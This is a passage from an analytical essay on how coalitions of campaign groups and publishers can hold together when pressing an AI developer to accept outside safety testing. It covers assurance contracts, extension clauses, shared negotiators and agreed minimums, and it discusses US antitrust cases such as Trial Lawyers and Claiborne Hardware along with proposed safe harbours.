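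A funder must guarantee the bonus, though the funder pays nothing if the pledge succeeds. The funder risks having to pay if members privately think the campaign isn't worth its cost, because Tabarrok's model predicts that the pledge will then fall exactly one signer short. Here, three groups would sign and collect $50,000 each.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) describes an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which dominant assurance contracts increased the supply of public goods. Tabarrok, who has since run more experiments with them, writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the refund bonuses work. However, he invented the idea, and it is easier to make it work in a laboratory than it would be in a political campaign. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts cannot raise much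 money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some minimum. In an example from Tabarrok's own paper, the organiser doesn't know what the good is worth to each person, and the most profitable contract succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce.

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) objects that Tabarrok's result needs an exact threshold, below which the money achieves nothing. The five groups have such a threshold by assumption, but most coalitions just get weaker as members leave. They can write a minimum number of members into the pledge, but it has little effect if nobody believes they would give up below that number. If nine of ten newspapers would sue anyway, the tenth can safely ignore a pledge that requires all ten.

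Employers can also punish the few employees who sign a pledge that fails. In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman (2026) proposes that an administrator keep the signatures private and publish all the names at once when a set number of people, such as 200, have signed. If too few sign, the administrator destroys the list. In Cashman's model, this recruits more people than an open letter only if a committed core exists and the threshold is reachable and high enough to protect the signers. The gain may be small. In one example, people will sign when conditions reach 0.618 on the model's scale, compared with 0.643 for an open letter.

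The administrator of a pledge could leak the signers' names, and infiltrators could sign and then recant on the day of publication. If 200 names are enough to protect the signers and up to 30 people might recant, the threshold should be 230. If the pledge fails, the administrator should also hide the count, because the employer would learn from it how weak the campaign is.

### Disclosing offers

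A coalition can require members to report any offer from the developer and to wait, perhaps for two weeks, before accepting it. The rule is most useful in a stag hunt, where a rumour of one separate deal can start a rush to settle. A member that hears its partners have turned down offers has more reason to hold out.

The waiting period also gives the other members time to make a counter-offer. If the developer offers A and B just over $10 million each, C, D and E stand to lose $30 million between them, and they need to persuade only one of the two to stay. Few campaign groups have enough money to do this, but publishers might.

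However, disclosure can backfire. A and B may still take the money, and news of their offers may persuade the other three to give up too. A duty to disclose also slows talks that a member may have good reason to keep quiet. A developer can ask for a confidentiality agreement before it makes an offer, so the rule has to forbid members from signing one.

### A shared negotiator

If one negotiator handles all the talks, the developer can't make members separate offers, and members don't have to guess what the others are hearing. This works only if members give up the right to negotiate alone and the developer is willing to talk to the negotiator.

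A single negotiator also gives the developer only one person to win over. A negotiator who hopes for a job with the developer, or for credit as a peacemaker, may accept less than the members would. A vote on every settlement guards against this, but the number of votes required matters. If three of the five groups can approve a settlement for all, the developer can get three votes for almost nothing by asking the groups in turn. If approval takes four groups, the votes would cost it $10 million. Requiring unanimity would make buying votes too expensive, but it would also let any group veto a deal that the other four want.

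### An agreed minimum

Members can also agree that none of them will settle below a stated minimum. The developer needs two signatures and will spend up to $35 million, so a monetary minimum protects the five groups by itself only if it is at least $17.5 million per group. A group offered $15 million would then have to refuse it for the sake of the others, even though the offer is worth more to that group than the commitment.

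A minimum can instead list safety terms, such as testing by outside experts before every release. A member that settles alone can then also take a grant, but it cannot give up the testing in exchange. Vague terms would let a developer meet the minimum with a week of testing by a friendly contractor, so the list has to state who tests, for how long and who sees the results. Every added detail gives members something else to disagree about. The developer may also offer nothing beyond the minimum.

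### Settling without changing sides

A looser rule lets members settle separately if they neither endorse the developer nor drop the joint demand. A group could accept early access to new models, say publicly that this is not enough, and keep campaigning for outside testing. The rule could also stop the developer from using the group's name the way OpenAI used Common Sense Media's name to recruit other child-safety groups.

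A settler that keeps campaigning can greatly reduce the others' losses. In the earlier coalition of ten, each departure cut the chance of winning by five percentage points, which cost the other nine members $4.5 million in total. If a settler keeps campaigning and its departure cuts the chance by only one point, the cost falls to $900,000.

A developer that mainly wants silence or praise will pay much less for a deal that includes neither. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a group can keep the demand on its website but stop mentioning it. Attorney General Bonta did roughly what the rule would require when he gave up one objection to OpenAI's restructuring, kept his other powers and later sued. But Bonta has a public office and its budget, while a small charity that depends on a developer's grant has much more to lose by speaking up.

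### What one member gets, all must get

The strongest protection against selective offers is an extension clause, which requires that anything given to one member be given to all. Each of the five groups could promise to accept a payment only if the developer offers it to all five on the same terms. The testing commitment would still cost the developer $35 million, and the developer would still need two signatures to break the threat.

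Without the clause, a pivotal group costs the developer just over $10 million. With it, the other four groups can claim the same sum, which brings the total to just over $50 million, so the developer would rather make the commitment.

Offers in turn fail as well. As before, the developer starts with A and ends with E.

1. If one group has signed when the developer reaches E, E is pivotal and wants more than $10 million. The developer won't pay that to all five, so E holds and the threat survives.
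2. If one group has signed when the developer reaches D, D knows that E will hold. D would lose the commitment only by signing, so it also wants more than $10 million, and the developer again refuses.
3. C and B can count on the groups after them in the same way. A could sign for a token sum without doing any harm, but one signature is no use to the developer.

A most-favoured-nation clause would not have this effect, because it covers only members that have already settled. If one group had signed, buying E would mean paying two groups just over $10 million each, well below $35 million. D could no longer count on E, and the coalition would unravel as before.

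When the developer makes offers in turn, a fine for settling alone must exceed $12.5 million to deter it, even though a group's whole stake is $10 million. The first group to settle must recover both the fine and the $10 million it gives up. The second needs to recover only the fine, since it expects the developer to buy a later group if it refuses. The developer is therefore deterred only when $10 million plus two fines exceeds $35 million.

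Members can get the effect of an extension clause without the developer's cooperation by agreeing to share any payment equally. E would keep only a fifth of what the developer paid it, so it would want more than $50 million to sign.

The clause is weaker when members value the commitment differently. Suppose the commitment is worth $4 million each to A and B and $14 million each to C, D and E. The developer can offer all five just over $4 million. A and B sign regardless of what the others do, and C, D and E then take the money because they have already lost the commitment. The developer spends about $20 million and saves $35 million. A minimum of $7 million each would prevent this, because five such payments would cost the developer the full $35 million it saves, but A and B would have to refuse offers they would like to accept.

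Some rewards are also hard to extend to every group. A developer can give five groups a grant each, but it may have only one advisory board seat to offer. It can also hire a group's director a year later without calling the job a payment.

The clause also doesn't address pessimism about whether other groups will hold out. An offer of $100,000 to each group complies with the clause, and all five will still sign if each expects the others to. To prevent this, the groups need a pledge that becomes binding once enough of them have joined, or at least a way to talk to each other.

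### What American antitrust law allows

Most of these rules are agreements not to deal with someone except on shared terms. Between competing businesses, such agreements can be illegal.

The leading case on joint refusals over price is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). In 1983 about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., earned most of their living by defending poor people at public expense, for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. They agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more, and about 90% of them stopped. Within ten days the criminal courts were close to collapse. The city raised the rate to $35, and the lawyers went back to work.

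The Court held that the lawyers had fixed prices, which is illegal per se, meaning that a court need not ask whether the group had market power or did any good. The lawyers argued that better pay would improve the defence of the poor, but the Court held that this did not excuse them. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects people who jointly ask the government for something, even a law that would hurt their competitors, but it did not protect the lawyers because they had used a boycott to get the legislation they wanted.

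The Court had treated a political boycott differently eight years earlier. In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, demanded changes from local officials, including desegregated schools, black police officers and an end to verbal abuse by the police. When they got no satisfactory answer, they stopped buying from white merchants. A state court later ordered the organisers to pay more than $1.25 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott and that the organisers could owe damages only for losses caused by violence. In the lawyers' case, the Court distinguished the two boycotts because the lawyers wanted an economic advantage for themselves.

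The residents also made separate deals, in a sense. They lifted the boycott for some merchants in February 1967, the month the town of Port Gibson hired its first black policeman, and reimposed it on all white merchants in 1969 after a police shooting.

A joint demand for safety terms could fall on either side of this line, depending on who makes it and what they withhold. Neither of the two cases involved anything like AI safety, so the table gives an interpretation of them.

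| Joint action | Closest precedent | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign groups ask lawmakers or a court to require outside testing | *Noerr-Pennington* | Low |
| Campaign groups urge people to stop using a chatbot until its developer accepts testing | *Claiborne Hardware* | Low, if the groups want nothing for themselves |
| Competing publishers refuse to license articles until the developer accepts testing | Neither case fits well | Uncertain |
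| Competing publishers refuse to license articles below a shared price | *Trial Lawyers* | High |

Publishers in the third row could argue that they gain nothing from safer models beyond what the public gains, but a court might still see them as competitors agreeing not to sell. If the publishers also demanded higher fees, their position would be close to the lawyers'. Campaign groups should be equally careful about asking for grants as well as testing.

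The rules on offers and minimums carry the same risk for publishers. The American Action Forum describes a recent settlement between the Justice Department and Agri Stats, a company whose exchange of sensitive information allegedly helped meat producers raise prices. Newspapers that report every bid to one another could face a similar complaint.

Coalitions that want several developers to act at once have another problem, because an agreement between rival developers to slow down may be illegal. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September 2026 lawsuit, based on subscribers' interests, that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. A campaign group that collected promises from each developer, all conditional on the others', would risk being accused of organising such an agreement. It would be safer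 to ask a legislature or a court to bind them all.

### Guidance and proposed safe harbours

American officials have offered little guidance on any of this. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, and the comment period closed on 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists joint licensing, conditional dealing, information sharing and labour collaborations among the inquiry's subjects.

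Several groups asked for safe harbours, which are conditions under which the agencies promise not to object. ICLE, a law and economics centre, wants to restore one from the old guidelines that covered collaborations whose members together hold no more than 20% of a market. That would help publishers little, because a coalition large enough to worry a developer would probably exceed 20%, and the old safe harbour never covered price fixing. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for sharing data that is anonymous, combined or old enough to be harmless. Members could then publish last year's average price per article but not this week's offer.

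The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Lawfare published a similar proposal, modelled on an existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to let AI developers share information about threats.

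The developers wanted more than that, and had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

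In a November poll for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts mostly opposed an exemption and favoured guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a plan in advance. One warned that safety benefits should not be weighed against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case in which engineers unsuccessfully defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures.

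Almost all of these proposals would protect developers that cooperate with each other, not the people pressuring them. Vincent and colleagues, however, want safe harbours for writers, researchers and others who bargain jointly with AI companies. They also point to *Parker* immunity, a doctrine that exempts restraints imposed by a state itself from federal antitrust law. A state could therefore set up and supervise joint bargaining for its publishers, but this would require a willing legislature, and AI developers would lobby against it.

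### The case against binding rules

A rule that stops a bad separate deal can also stop a good one. In the earlier example of an offer worth 37 points, the most pessimistic group would think that a ban on settling had left every member 17 points worse off, and it might be right. Delay does more harm when the blocked deal offers safety commitments than when it offers money.

Binding rules can also shrink the coalition before it starts. A moderate group that expects to want a compromise may refuse to join, and as an outsider it can settle on any terms and praise the developer freely. The coalition of ten has a 50% chance of winning, which falls by five percentage points for each missing member. With no rule, two members might settle, leaving a 40% chance. If a strict rule kept everyone who joined but deterred three moderates from joining, the chance would be 35%.

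The coalition could offer moderates the looser rule, which lets them settle but not endorse, and keep the extension clause for members that want it. The developer would then approach the moderates first, so this is safe only if the coalition's threat would still work without them.

An expiry date on the agreement can also limit the damage. Members might agree to hold out for six months and then decide again, which gives a group tempted to settle a reason to wait and gives the developer a deadline. The developer may simply wait too, if it thinks the coalition will not renew. That risk is smaller for a coalition that wants tests on a model due for release in four months than for one that wants a law.
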